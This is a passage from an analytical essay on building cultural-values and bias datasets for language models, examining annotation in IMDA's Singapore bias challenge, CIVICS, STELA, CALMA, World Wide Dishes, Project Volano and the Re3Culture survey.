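The in-person round had separate sessions in English and in regional languages. An annotator for each country, proficient in its language, judged the regional-language replies, while IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English replies for all nine countries. The table gives the share of flagged replies that the judges accepted.

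| Category | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% (103 of 218) | 69.6% (245 of 352) |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% (88 of 180) | 64.8% (214 of 330) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% (115 of 207) | 63.8% (190 of 298) |
| Socio-economic status | 46.2% (67 of 145) | 66.2% (186 of 281) |
| Unique challenges | 44.3% (35 of 79) | 77.3% (92 of 119) |
| All | 49.2% (408 of 829) | 67.2% (927 of 1,380) |

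IMDA takes the gap as a sign that models' safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that other factors could have affected it. An obvious one is the change of judges. The open category, meant for biases specific to one country, had the lowest acceptance rate when IMDA's staff judged it and the highest when the countries' own annotators did. This suggests the staff may have missed some local prejudices, but doesn't prove it, because the two groups judged different replies.

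The tables list only 17 of the 2,209 in-person submissions as disputed. The organisers, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, reserved the right to make the final scoring decision in any dispute, rather than leaving it to the specialists from the country concerned. The 857 rejections probably contain far more disagreement than the 17 disputes, since in each rejection a specialist saw a bias and an annotator didn't accept the submission.

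IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project and highly subjective, and reports that acceptance rates varied significantly across countries and languages. Annotators struggled with the binary choice, and some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better. IMDA thinks more annotators for the regional languages would have helped. It also suggests expanding the list of biases through more qualitative research, such as focus groups with more domain experts. That would bring in more experts but wouldn't show whether other members of the community agree with them.

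### When a bias is also a value

A list of biases specifies values indirectly. The Chinese team's example of gender bias was the idea that women should look after the home while men earn money. Some people in China believe families should work this way. A cultural values dataset could therefore record the idea as a perceived community value, while a bias benchmark could count it as a failure. A developer who trained a model on the dataset and tested it on the benchmark would be penalizing the model for expressing a view it was trained to express.

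The same problem could arise with the fictional chatbot that told the daughter to stay in Singapore. Its reply matched the label in its training data, but an annotator might reasonably consider the reply gender-biased, especially if the chatbot gave her brother different advice.

One of IMDA's borderline cases involved a man from Bihar, a state in eastern India, who was looking for a partner. The model suggested cities in Bihar, and its reply was flagged for ignoring other regions. IMDA questioned whether the model should be penalised, because people in India commonly look for a partner who shares their regional culture. Here the organisers defended a local custom against someone who had applied a more general ideal of inclusion.

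In another case, an Indonesian prompt described a devout Muslim whose wife, a graduate, didn't want to give up her career. The request was for advice that would persuade her to quit, and the model gave it in religious terms. The stated reason for the flag was that the advice was "not necessarily accurate even within this religious context". That is a judgment about a wife's duties in Islam. Muslims disagree about those duties, and expertise in linguistics or sociology doesn't settle the disagreement.

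### Five researchers label 699 statements

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) did the expert work for *CIVICS* themselves. They collected 699 statements on LGBTQI rights, social welfare, immigration, disability rights and surrogacy from sources such as governments, civil rights organisations and news agencies. The statements cover five languages and nine national contexts (French- and English-speaking Canada count as two). The researchers then tested whether models agreed with the statements, disagreed or refused to answer.

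Five of the researchers labelled the values in each statement. Three had doctorates and two were graduate students, in fields such as philosophy and language technology. All five were white, between 25 and 45 years old, and based in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The dataset includes 101 statements from Turkey and 21 from Singapore.

The team chose languages its members knew at a native or near-native level, which guards against bad translation. This is less of a safeguard for Singapore, where the statements were in English, because someone from London can read a Singaporean ministry's statement on welfare without knowing how people in Singapore understand it.

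The researchers first labelled 50 statements each and agreed on a common set of labels. Three of them then labelled each statement separately, and the group met to discuss hard cases. Most of the differences they describe were about method. For a statement calling for international action against new anti-LGBT laws, two annotators chose "anti-discrimination", while the third added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". The group decided to include every relevant label and added some that were missing, such as "human dignity" and "right to housing".

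In the last stage, the three annotators discussed their disagreements on 156 statements, or 22% of the total. Afterwards, all three agreed on the labels for 638 of the 699 statements, which is 91.3%, although the paper gives 93.72%. Two of the three agreed on the remaining 61.

This level of agreement shows that colleagues could apply definitions they had worked out together, but it is weak evidence that people in Turkey or Singapore would apply the same ones. Pistilli and colleagues based the definitions on international human rights documents, much as PALMS based its positions partly on human rights law. Many of the labels they mention are rights, and none is a duty. A statement that children must support their parents would probably be labeled as a right of the parent, and the label would not record the child's obligation.

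Pistilli and colleagues did have a representative of the LGBTQI community review a sample of the statements, labels and reasons, and they say this improved the dataset's legitimacy. A reviewer like this can catch mistakes and offensive wording. But the dataset has 194 statements on LGBTQI rights from five countries, and one person could hardly speak for the people these statements affect in both Turkey and Canada, on any of the four grounds for representing a group.

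### A database that keeps experts' disagreements

CIVICS and the Singapore challenge both sought one verdict per item, whereas the Database of Religious History (DRH), based at the University of British Columbia, keeps conflicting verdicts. Scholars built the DRH for research on religion, not for training AI, but a developer could copy its method.

A contributor chooses a religious group, place or text, gives it a date range and a location on a map, and answers a long standard questionnaire about it. Possible answers to a question such as whether the group has a supreme high god include "yes", "no", "field doesn't know" and "I don't know". The last two distinguish what the discipline doesn't know from what the contributor doesn't know. The rater in the story about the father had neither option.

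*On the Category of Religion* (Monroe, Spicer and colleagues, 2023) explains who counts as an expert. Contributors should generally have completed all doctoral requirements except the dissertation at a recognised institution. Editors can make exceptions, for example for experts who have historically had no access to academic credentials. Editors recruit many contributors, but scholars can also nominate themselves, which makes elite academic networks less important. By November 2023, the database had more than 550 contributors and 1,200 entries.

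Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Coding culture*, use the Shang, who ruled part of China from about 1600 to 1046 BCE, to illustrate how the DRH handles disagreement between experts. Scholars disagree about whether the inscriptions on Shang divination bones show belief in a high god. In the DRH, one expert can answer "yes" and another can add a different answer. A second expert can also write a separate entry on the same topic, as Peopling the Past's *Interview with Gino Canlas of the Database of Religious History* (2023) describes. Users can then see that the field is divided, and roughly how.

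Other databases resolve such conflicts before publication. For *Pulotu*, a database of religious beliefs and practices in the Pacific, at least one more coder joins the discussion when two disagree. If they still can't clearly agree, they mark the answer as missing. In Grambank, a database of grammar, a specialist responsible for the question makes the final decision. Both methods are tidier than the DRH's, but users of the finished data see less evidence of disagreement.

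The DRH can only show a disagreement if a second expert records one. Contributors average about two entries each, so many topics probably have only one contributor. Slingerland and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on volunteers had left the database with relatively little data, unevenly spread across regions and periods. They point to a similar problem in a database of the world's languages, where experts had answered only the questions that interested them and filled in an average of 18% of the features per language. Grambank, which combines trained assistants with experts, reached 69%.

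A developer should be careful about copying the DRH's definition of a group. It covers people who share practices, beliefs or institutions, even if they don't think of themselves as a group, and a scholar may supply the name. This is sensible for the Shang, who can't be consulted. Living people might object if a dataset attributed values to them as members of a community they had never heard of.

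### The anthropologist as a consultant

An anthropologist who works as a consultant checks whether the questions make sense before anyone answers them, and doesn't have to say what a community believes. When scholars doubted that "religious group" was a coherent category, the DRH added separate questionnaires for places and texts. India's specialists did similar work in Singapore when they added caste.

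Slingerland and colleagues recommend broad consultation and repeated revision before data collection begins. They also suggest replacing questions that require a lot of interpretation with questions about observable things. For example, a team could ask whether a society has mortuary practices instead of whether it believes in an immaterial soul.

In the question about the ageing father, a consultant might replace "How strong is the child's duty?" with "Who lives with the parent?", "Who pays?" and "Whom would relatives criticise?" Informants would find these easier to answer, and the third would capture the remark about the brother. But a dataset with only the first two would record who pays and not what the payment means, a loss Orlowski and colleagues warn about. The consultant therefore has to keep some questions about meaning, even though raters will agree on them less often.

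Consultants cannot make a developer follow their advice. In Singapore, the specialists chose their countries' priorities, but the organisers chose the test's five categories after discussion with the partner institutes. A developer could show how it used consultants' advice by publishing their recommendations and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

### What the experts have in common

Experts from different countries may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. The DRH normally expects its contributors to be close to a doctorate, and all five CIVICS annotators had one or were in graduate school. Pistilli and colleagues cite research based on American opinion surveys that found language models already reflect the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. A panel of Singaporean academics could correct a model's bias towards American views and still reinforce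 its bias towards the views of graduates.

Class affects which problems seem important. The Indian specialists were right to report the attitude that household staff shouldn't use the lifts in residential buildings. A domestic worker might have ranked it well below unpaid wages, or might have named something the specialists had never noticed, but only the specialists voted in the workshops.

Academic discipline also affects which experts take part. Slingerland and colleagues say that many humanities scholars, perhaps most, are suspicious of or openly hostile to turning the historical record into data for mathematical analysis. Those who volunteer are presumably more comfortable with it, so an expert panel can lack the people who would object that a yes-or-no question about belief makes no sense.

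When experts share the same training, their agreement can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Monroe and colleagues had an algorithm sort religious groups by the experts' answers. The result closely matched the usual assumptions of religious studies and broadly matched the labels the experts had given their own entries. The researchers see this as evidence that scholars share a workable understanding of religion. They may be right, but the same experts supplied both the answers and the labels after learning the same categories, so the match is weaker evidence about the religious groups themselves.

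Finally, someone has to choose the experts. AI Singapore, a research institute, was the partner for Singapore and also developed SEA-LION, one of the four models tested. IMDA hid the models' names from participants, which reduces the risk of favouritism during the test but doesn't affect who took part. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, who argue for involving social scientists, also work at AI Singapore. Their affiliation is relevant to their argument but doesn't refute it.

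The recruiter may also affect what experts are willing to raise. China has 55 officially recognised ethnic minorities, but its team, recruited through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, put neither ethnicity nor religion in its top three. IMDA notes that religious bias also came up less often in China's part of the test. The specialists may have seen it as a minor problem, or they may have preferred not to discuss it in a project run by a foreign government. Recruiting a second group through a different kind of organisation would help to show which.

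### Comparing experts with community members

A developer can test whether expertise changes the labels by giving experts and ordinary members the same items. The Singapore challenge, CIVICS and the DRH weren't designed to do this. The closest comparison comes from Singapore, where trained annotators accepted 60.4% of the specialists' flags and 60.8% of those from online participants, whom IMDA doesn't describe as experts. But the two groups flagged different replies, so the similar rates don't show whether they would have agreed with each other.

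To compare experts with community members properly, a developer would have both groups label the same replies without seeing each other's answers, and would measure disagreement within each group as well as between them. Suppose two experts typically agree on 80 replies out of 100, and two community members on 70. If an expert and a community member agree on 72, expertise makes little difference to the labels. If they agree on only 55, the groups are probably applying different standards, and the developer should find out what those standards are before choosing between them.

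The instructions given to annotators matter as much as the choice of annotators. If experts report what they think the community values and members report their own values, the two groups' labels could differ on half the items without either group making a mistake.

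## Working with community groups and local mediators

A developer can bring community members together to work out their norms, instead of asking experts to report them. People in a group hear objections they hadn't considered, and they give reasons for their verdicts. But the people who persuade members to take part, and who turn the discussion into text the developer can use, have a lot of influence over the result.

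### How STELA turned discussion into rules

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was an early trial of this approach at Google DeepMind. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers asked members of four groups in the United States what they found inappropriate in a chatbot's replies. An outside firm recruited 44 people: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 9 Latinos and 12 Southeast Asians. The team chose these groups for their history of marginalisation and because recruiting them was feasible.

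Experts and researchers chose what the participants discussed. The team hired four experts from fields such as journalism and civil rights law, and each listed themes of hateful speech against a different group. Researchers then used a language model to generate hundreds of conversations on each theme, in which a user pushes a chatbot towards such speech. They picked six to ten for each session, leaving out anything obviously harmless or very toxic, because they wanted borderline cases that would start an argument.

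In one of these conversations, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged.

Participants rated the conversations at home on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They then joined a 90-minute video session of four to six people. A professional moderator took them through the same conversations, and they rated each one again without seeing the others' ratings. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge eligibility and sent the user to someone who could. Each group had two sessions, with different participants in each. In the first, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the team used the answers to prepare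 the second.

Two of the researchers wrote the rules from their notes and the transcripts. When a participant objected that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental. They kept rules that only one of them had found. They then merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. The merging sometimes changed what people had asked for. For example, the rule from the women's group was that a chatbot shouldn't make "too many assumptions" about the user, which permits a few, but the merged rule forbids any assumption the user hasn't explicitly confirmed.

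Four experts checked the rules against the participants' statements. The participants didn't have to agree on anything and didn't propose rules, so Bergman and colleagues describe the process as neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. A rule could be based on one participant's remark, whether or not the others shared it.

### How the rules differed from developers' rules

The team compared its rules with published rules for three models: Anthropic's Claude (57 rules, from 2023), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). Researchers sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows seven of these categories, with each one's share of the assignments and the number of assignments in brackets.

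| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% (25) | 37.5% (9) | 73.3% (11) | 10.6% (5) |
| Honest | 15.9% (13) | 20.8% (5) | 0% | 10.6% (5) |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% (1) | 0% | 21.3% (10) |
| Helpful | 4.9% (4) | 16.7% (4) | 6.7% (1) | 19.1% (9) |
| Humble | 4.9% (4) | 4.2% (1) | 0% | 12.8% (6) |
| Factual | 2.4% (2) | 8.3% (2) | 6.7% (1) | 10.6% (5) |
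| Respects rights | 11.0% (9) | 0% | 13.3% (2) | 0% |

The participants mostly wanted fair, well-sourced answers that admitted uncertainty. They complained repeatedly that the chatbot gave no sources. In a session with African Americans, the chatbot attributed their underrepresentation in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant called this partly correct but pointed out that states don't give Black schools the same services.

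Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose knowledge others often dismiss may especially want a chatbot not to do the same. That could be true, but the choice of material probably explains part of the difference. The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations, which are the most likely to produce rules against harm. The remaining conversations were about prejudice, which invites rules about impartiality.

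The absence of a rights category is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' definition of that category includes freedom from discrimination, but they classified the participants' rule against prejudice under impartiality. The participants did object to discrimination, though they didn't use the language of rights.

A second outside review checked the rules against legal standards, human rights principles and good practice in online safety. The team left that feedback out of the published rules to keep them faithful to the participants, but reported tensions between the feedback and the rules. The team concluded that deferring to experts may sometimes be "a necessary corrective". A developer who takes this view should tell participants beforehand that experts can overrule their advice.

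### CALMA and the choice of dimensions

STELA's participants reacted to conversations that other people had chosen. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a process developed at MIT that avoids this by first asking a group which dimensions, or "axes", matter when judging a model. One axis might be how much a history answer covers the world beyond the user's own country. The group can leave open where a good answer should fall on that axis.

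Researchers tested a four-step process with 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India. Both groups judged an assistant the researchers had set up to help high school students in India with history.

1. The researchers explained the assistant's purpose and taught participants how to label text, using examples from an unrelated subject so as not to suggest answers.
2. Participants asked the assistant whatever they liked. The MIT group chose topics such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group chose topics such as colonial rule and Kashmir.
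3. Participants labelled the values they saw in the replies, including a small set of replies that everyone labelled, then grouped their labels.
4. Each group met to compare labels, define a final set of dimensions and rank them.

The labels varied widely even for the same text. MIT students described one paragraph about Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". The Indian and MIT groups both used the word "bias", which a developer counting labels by computer would have recorded as agreement, but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group stressed slavery and the treatment of Indigenous peoples.

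The MIT group chose six dimensions and the Indian group chose eleven. Both included sources, empathy and language difficulty. Only the Indian group named how far the assistant tells users what to think, which school of thought it follows, and whether it notices a false premise in a question. The MIT group, unlike the Indian group, had a separate dimension for whether the assistant admits the limits of its information.

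Several of these dimensions aren't neutral. The Indian group's definition of "inclusive", for instance, requires the assistant to include the perspectives of both coloniser and colonised. One participant said a value only becomes visible through "where we stand along the dimension". If so, a group can't fully separate choosing the dimensions from taking positions on them.

The researchers still influenced the outcome. They chose the assistant, and they changed the training after early participants produced labels such as "summary" and "conclusion". They also arranged the labels by similarity on the board the groups discussed. But participants had far more control over the content than in STELA. In the fictional case of the ageing father, a STELA group would read a reply the researchers had picked and say what was wrong with it. A CALMA group would ask its own questions first, and might name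 a dimension missing from the story's three labels, such as "whether the reply considers the brother".

### What community ambassadors do

World Wide Dishes, which began at Oxford, collected knowledge about food. By the end of April 2024, it had gathered 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Its organisers wrote in detail about the work of mediators, so the project is unusually good evidence about that work, though not about moral values. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), who wrote *The Human Labour of Data Work*, nearly all served as the project's "community ambassadors", so they are assessing their own work.

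When social media posts brought in fewer contributions than the ambassadors had hoped, they wrote to friends and relatives individually to recruit them. They also vouched for the project. One had taught free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them.

The university's ethics reviewers had approved a long consent form that contributors couldn't understand, even in their own languages. After ambassadors pointed this out, the organisers wrote a shorter form and explained terms such as "cookies". In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where some contributors couldn't get online, an ambassador filled in the forms for them.

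Ambassadors also reviewed entries from their own regions and corrected the data. One noticed that the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups, were underrepresented. When entries conflicted, the organisers consulted ambassadors but didn't rule on which version of a dish was authentic. The same dish might use cassava in one part of a country and maize meal in another.

Contributors often had to phone their mothers or grandmothers for details. Hall and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge is spread across families and that data collection should let people answer together. This makes sense for recipes, but on the question about the ageing father, a daughter who consults her mother about what she owes her parents may no longer give her own view. A project on values would need to collect individual answers before family answers and store them separately.

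### Organisations as mediators in Project Volano

Microsoft's *Project Volano* works through existing membership organisations. Its first use is helping marginalised communities shape how AI-generated images portray them. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with two Kenyan organisations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and an American organisation for people with dwarfism. They argue that because an organisation has a defined membership and existing ways to discuss things, researchers don't have to assume that everyone with a disability shares an identity.

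One project lead from each organisation worked on the project three days a week for three months. Each lead chose about ten pictures that represented the community well, explained why, and developed themes such as education or family pride. The leads then consulted members in their usual way, and each built a library of 400 annotated photographs. Finally, they rated about 300 AI-generated images on a scale from 1 to 5.

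The leads tended to choose pictures that countered a stereotype. One picked footballers of short stature playing a game, to show that athletic ability doesn't depend on height. But the American lead also wanted some images to show strangers staring at a person with dwarfism, because that still happens and leaving it out would be misleading. A library like this records how an organisation wants others to see its members, which can differ from how they live.

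Microsoft required a similar number of sub-themes in each theme and of pictures in each sub-theme, so that no topic would dominate later training. It also asked for a single score for each AI-generated image, which doesn't record why an image failed. Thieme and colleagues cite social scientists who instead judge cultural images by incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation. This is a form of thick evaluation, named after Geertz's thick description. It would distinguish a badly drawn braille display (incorrectness) from a correct drawing that makes the person using it look pitiable (connotation).

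The project kept the single score because leads couldn't consistently separate how well an image represented people from how well the model had drawn it. Other researchers had a similar problem with yes-or-no labels in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), where community members disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was an appropriate depiction. The researchers acknowledge that their final labels don't capture such disputes, and chose them partly because they are simple to calculate.

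### Who controlled each step

The four projects divided the work differently.

| Project | Who framed the questions | Who received pay | Who could refuse | Who wrote the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Experts chose themes and researchers chose conversations; participants could suggest more themes | Participants, at $75 an hour | Participants could skip questions or leave, but had no veto over the rules | Two researchers |
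| CALMA | Researchers chose the assistant; participants chose most of the topics | Participants, at $17 an hour | Participants, who could also record disagreement with the group's definitions | The participants, in discussion |
| World Wide Dishes | Organisers wrote the form; community members added questions | No contributor | Contributors, though the request often came from a friend or relative | Contributors, with help from ambassadors; organisers cleaned the entries |
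| Project Volano | Microsoft designed the steps; each organisation chose its themes | The organisations, under contract | The organisations, before signing | Project leads explained their pictures; GPT-4o turned the explanations into prompts |

In these projects, people whose only role was to contribute could not block publication of the whole result. Refusing mostly meant not taking part, which leaves a developer free to continue with more willing people.

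### Mediators as gatekeepers

Mediators who recruit contributors can also leave people out. One World Wide Dishes ambassador noticed that Hausa contributors were missing and reached them through a personal contact. The gap would have remained if she had not noticed it or had not known anyone. Most of the organisers were machine learning researchers who recruited through their own professional networks, which created an obvious risk of elite capture.

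Hall and colleagues respond that they made ambassadors members of the research team, with a say in the form, the website and the published paper. This gave ambassadors more power in relation to the university, but contributors gained no more power over the ambassadors, who ran the WhatsApp groups and enforced the rules.

Project Volano gives one person in each organisation even more authority. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), the team trained a model for each organisation to predict its lead's ratings, and treated those ratings as the community's. The justification is that leads had earned this authority by building consensus among members before they rated anything.

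The team measured the models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50 for the three organisations, significantly better than the same model without the training. They also scored higher than LLaVAScore, the strongest ready-made measure, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

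The test compared the models only with the leads, so it can't show whether the other 600 members of the Kenyan short stature organisation, or the 7,500 members of the American one, would have given similar ratings. When the lead for the vision impairment organisation rated images a second time, the two sets of ratings had an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Asking 20 other members to rate 50 of the same images would be an easy way to check whether the lead's ratings represent theirs. Thieme says in Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* that there is no "ground truth" for how people should be represented, which is a good reason not to rely on a single rater.

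A mediator may also have a commercial interest. The prosthetics manufacturer Ottobock worked with Microsoft on libraries for people with limb differences, which contain material from more than 60 people, according to Microsoft's *Dear AI, here’s how to portray amputees correctly*. Ottobock presumably knows this community well and can reach it easily, but because it sells prostheses, a developer should check whether the libraries include enough people who choose not to wear one.

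### Dominant voices

Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations of the wider society, and men were overrepresented in both of their groups. They suggest holding smaller sessions for people who might otherwise stay silent, or bringing in researchers and advocates to support marginalised views. But relying on researchers and advocates again raises the problem of experts speaking for community members.

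The time available can also affect whether a group reaches consensus. Six MIT students met in person and found it fairly easy to agree. Twelve Indian participants met online, lost time to technical faults and disagreed about whether they had reached consensus. Some blamed the lack of time, and others admitted that they hadn't been willing to compromise. Part of the difference between the two groups' lists may therefore come from how the meetings went rather than from Indian and American values.

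Both STELA and CALMA had participants give their own ratings or rankings before and after the discussion. This is a useful safeguard because a developer can see whose answers changed. Comparing the two sets won't show whether a participant changed her mind because of a good argument or because everyone else in the session disagreed with her, so it helps to ask her in private.

### Pay and unpaid labour

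STELA paid each of its 44 participants $150 for a half-hour survey and a 90-minute session. World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors. Hall and colleagues say they would have preferred to pay but had no funding, and that paying people scattered across many countries is difficult. Instead, they told volunteers how much work to expect and what would happen to the data, and gave credit to those who agreed to receive it.

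That answer is honest, but it doesn't remove the pressure on people to help. Some ambassadors were uncomfortable asking friends and relatives to work for free and became selective about whom they approached. The lack of pay was therefore unfair to contributors and also affected who contributed. The organisers also worried about presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", since better data can't by itself undo the history that left these communities out.

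Some of the work behind a dataset never appears in it. Ambassadors ran office hours to explain image licences, and answered questions through their personal WhatsApp accounts because contributors preferred it to email. The organisers still had to delete pictures whose licences they couldn't confirm, so some people's work was wasted. A developer who budgets only for completed entries will underestimate the cost. Hall and colleagues recommend making mediation a formal, supported role.

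### Small groups read as whole communities

The leaderboard on the World Wide Dishes website listed 33 dishes from the Philippines, all from one contributor, and 85 dishes from Algeria, from four contributors. A model trained on the Philippine entries would learn what one person knows about Filipino food, though the label would give only the country.

Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and their rules aren't exhaustive, but they still compare the four communities' concerns. For example, they report that the Southeast Asian groups stressed helpfulness more than the women's groups did (8 of 30 category assignments versus 2 of 21). A few remarks could produce that gap. The groups also discussed different conversations, so the comparison can't separate what people care about from what the researchers showed them.

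Soni and colleagues are stricter. They chose participants to test the process rather than to represent anyone, and say that nobody should treat the resulting dimensions as a community's preferences. But this warning is in an appendix and is easily lost once someone copies the dimensions into a training set. It would be safer to label every entry with its source, such as "nine Latino participants, United States, early 2023", how many participants raised the point, and whether anyone disagreed.

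## Surveying a sample of community members

A discussion among nine people can show why they hold a view, but not how common it is in their community. To estimate that, a developer has to ask many members and make sure no single age group or region dominates. Yao and colleagues tried this in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their dataset, Re3Culture, links participants' backgrounds to their answers to both general values questionnaires and concrete questions someone might ask a chatbot.

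### PRISM, the earlier model

Re3Culture builds on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which kept every individual's answers. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers described their backgrounds, then talked to language models and rated the replies. The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and linked each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile.

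If a dataset holds only majority labels, nobody can find out later who disagreed. PRISM's records let other researchers regroup the raters by age or religion, or ask questions the original team hadn't considered, as Yao and colleagues later did. But people who do online tasks in English are unrepresentative of most countries' populations, and a rating doesn't show which value motivated it.

### Who took part in Re3Culture

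Yao and colleagues hired local annotation firms after finding that Prolific, a website that researchers often use to find participants, had only dozens of people for China and Singapore and a few hundred for Japan and South Korea. Candidates had to have a sustained affiliation with the culture and at least some familiarity with language models. They answered screening questions about their nationality, birthplace, residence, language and religion, and the culture they and their families identified with most.

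The team selected eligible candidates in batches, prioritizing people from groups the sample lacked and updating the priorities after each batch. In all four countries, it considered age, gender, and a third characteristic that differed by country.

| Country | Answered questionnaires | Answered concrete questions (estimate) | Answers to concrete questions | Different questions | Third characteristic |
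|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 210 | 134 | 2,047 | 1,500 | Five regions |
| Japan | 186 | 100 | 1,314 | 880 | Major metropolitan area or elsewhere |
| South Korea | 186 | 97 | 1,167 | 706 | Major metropolitan area or elsewhere |
| Singapore | 342 | 173 | 1,874 | 1,133 | Ethnicity |

The paper's abstract mentions more than 700 participants, but the data cover 924. All 924 answered the questionnaires, though the reported averages per person imply that only about 504 went on to the concrete questions.

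This selection method gives broad coverage but not a random sample. A group's share of the participants can differ from its share of the population, so if 60% of Singaporean participants hold a view, a developer can't conclude that 60% of Singaporeans do.

### Answering each question twice

Participants watched a training video they couldn't skip, then worked through at least 12 questions or three hours of tasks. Each time, they chose one of 15 topics, such as family, and a narrower subtopic, such as the obligations of family members. They then wrote and ranked three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave in that area.

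They then picked a question from a pool and rated it from 1 to 5 on its importance to the culture's values, its distinctiveness and its likelihood in real life. If any rating was below 4, they had to pick another question. Once a question passed, they saw a list of values, usually no more than 12, and selected and ranked the ones that mattered. They could also add missing values. They then wrote an answer based on their ranking and described behaviour to avoid. They did all this first for the community's view and then for their own.

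One participant in Singapore chose the question of whether a person should stay in the background rather than seek the spotlight. The participant ranked the community's values as modesty first, rewarding competence second and social harmony third, but personally put rewarding competence first, followed by personal growth and being genuine. A dataset with a single answer per person would have recorded only one of these rankings.

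The same procedure would have suited the woman in the story about the ageing father. She could have recorded her relatives' expectations and her own view separately, and added fairness between siblings if the list didn't include it.

### Differences within and between the four cultures

To compare groups, Yao and colleagues used a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values, with each item scored from 0 to 5. They averaged each person's scores for each value, then subtracted that person's average across all ten values so that someone who tends to agree with everything wouldn't seem to hold every value strongly. They then averaged these adjusted scores within each group and calculated the mean gap between pairs of groups across the ten values.

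Demographic groups within a culture, such as younger and older people, differed by 0.306 points, about 86% as much as the 0.354-point difference between cultures. (The two figures appear in one sentence, without a table, and this reading assumes they are listed in the same order as the groups they describe.) On these figures, a developer who asked only young people in Seoul could misjudge South Korea almost as badly as one who asked people in Japan.

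The result agrees with the national survey evidence on variation within countries, but there are two reasons to think 86% is too high. First, small groups differ by chance more than large ones. Dividing the Chinese sample equally among five regions would leave 42 people in each. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, two such groups drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.14 on average, compared with about 0.06 for two groups of 200. Second, all four countries are in Asia, and most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, so the gap between cultures would probably be larger if the study had included Brazil or Sweden.

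### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Many cultural values datasets rely on survey questions. In *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues), for example, a model has to predict how a person with given demographic characteristics would rate a value. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) says it is unclear how to turn such ratings into behaviour. A survey may show that most Singaporeans call family very important, but that doesn't settle whether a daughter should take a job abroad. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds that multiple-choice tests measure a model's knowledge of values rather than which values it favours.

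Re3Culture has participants' questionnaire answers and their rankings of values in concrete situations, so Yao and colleagues could test how well the questionnaire predicts the rankings. A language model assigned each ranked value to one of Schwartz's ten. When a participant gave two values different priorities in a situation, their questionnaire put the values in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from participants with very different profiles did worse, so the questionnaire does contain some information about the individual.

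Three features of the test probably lowered the score. The questionnaire has only about two items per value. Any mistake the language model made in sorting the values would push the result towards 50%. The researchers also kept only questions on which people could reasonably rank the values differently, which are where general priorities should help least. General priorities might predict easier decisions better than 53%, but a developer shouldn't use them to infer answers to dilemmas.

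Priorities change with the topic, which is part of the difficulty. Averaged across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 versus 0.153, as shares of the total value weight). On personal life choices, self-direction had much more weight than conformity (0.361 versus 0.115). The daughter's question could belong under family obligations or life direction, and that choice could affect which values people bring to it. The list of values that participants saw also changed with the question, which may account for some of the difference between topics.

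### What preferences and answers leave out

Yao and colleagues used PRISM to test whether a preference for one reply over another reveals a value. They sampled 200 of its participants and had GPT-5.4 classify the reasons these participants gave in 775 conversations about values or controversies. Agreement with values came up in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 29.5% for factual quality and 17.4% for good writing.

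People did not consistently mention values more often when the two replies differed more in their values. They mentioned values in 5.7% of cases for the quarter of reply pairs with the most similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two quarters, and 10.4% for the quarter with the most different values. These figures count only the reasons people stated. Someone may call a reply helpful because it fits their values, so values could affect more than 11.4% of preferences, though a developer still can't tell which ones.

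Written answers can also hide values. Two participants in Singapore considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice, but one prioritised educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised people's freedom to choose. They would probably disagree about a government information campaign, yet a dataset that kept only their conclusions would contain the same answer for both.

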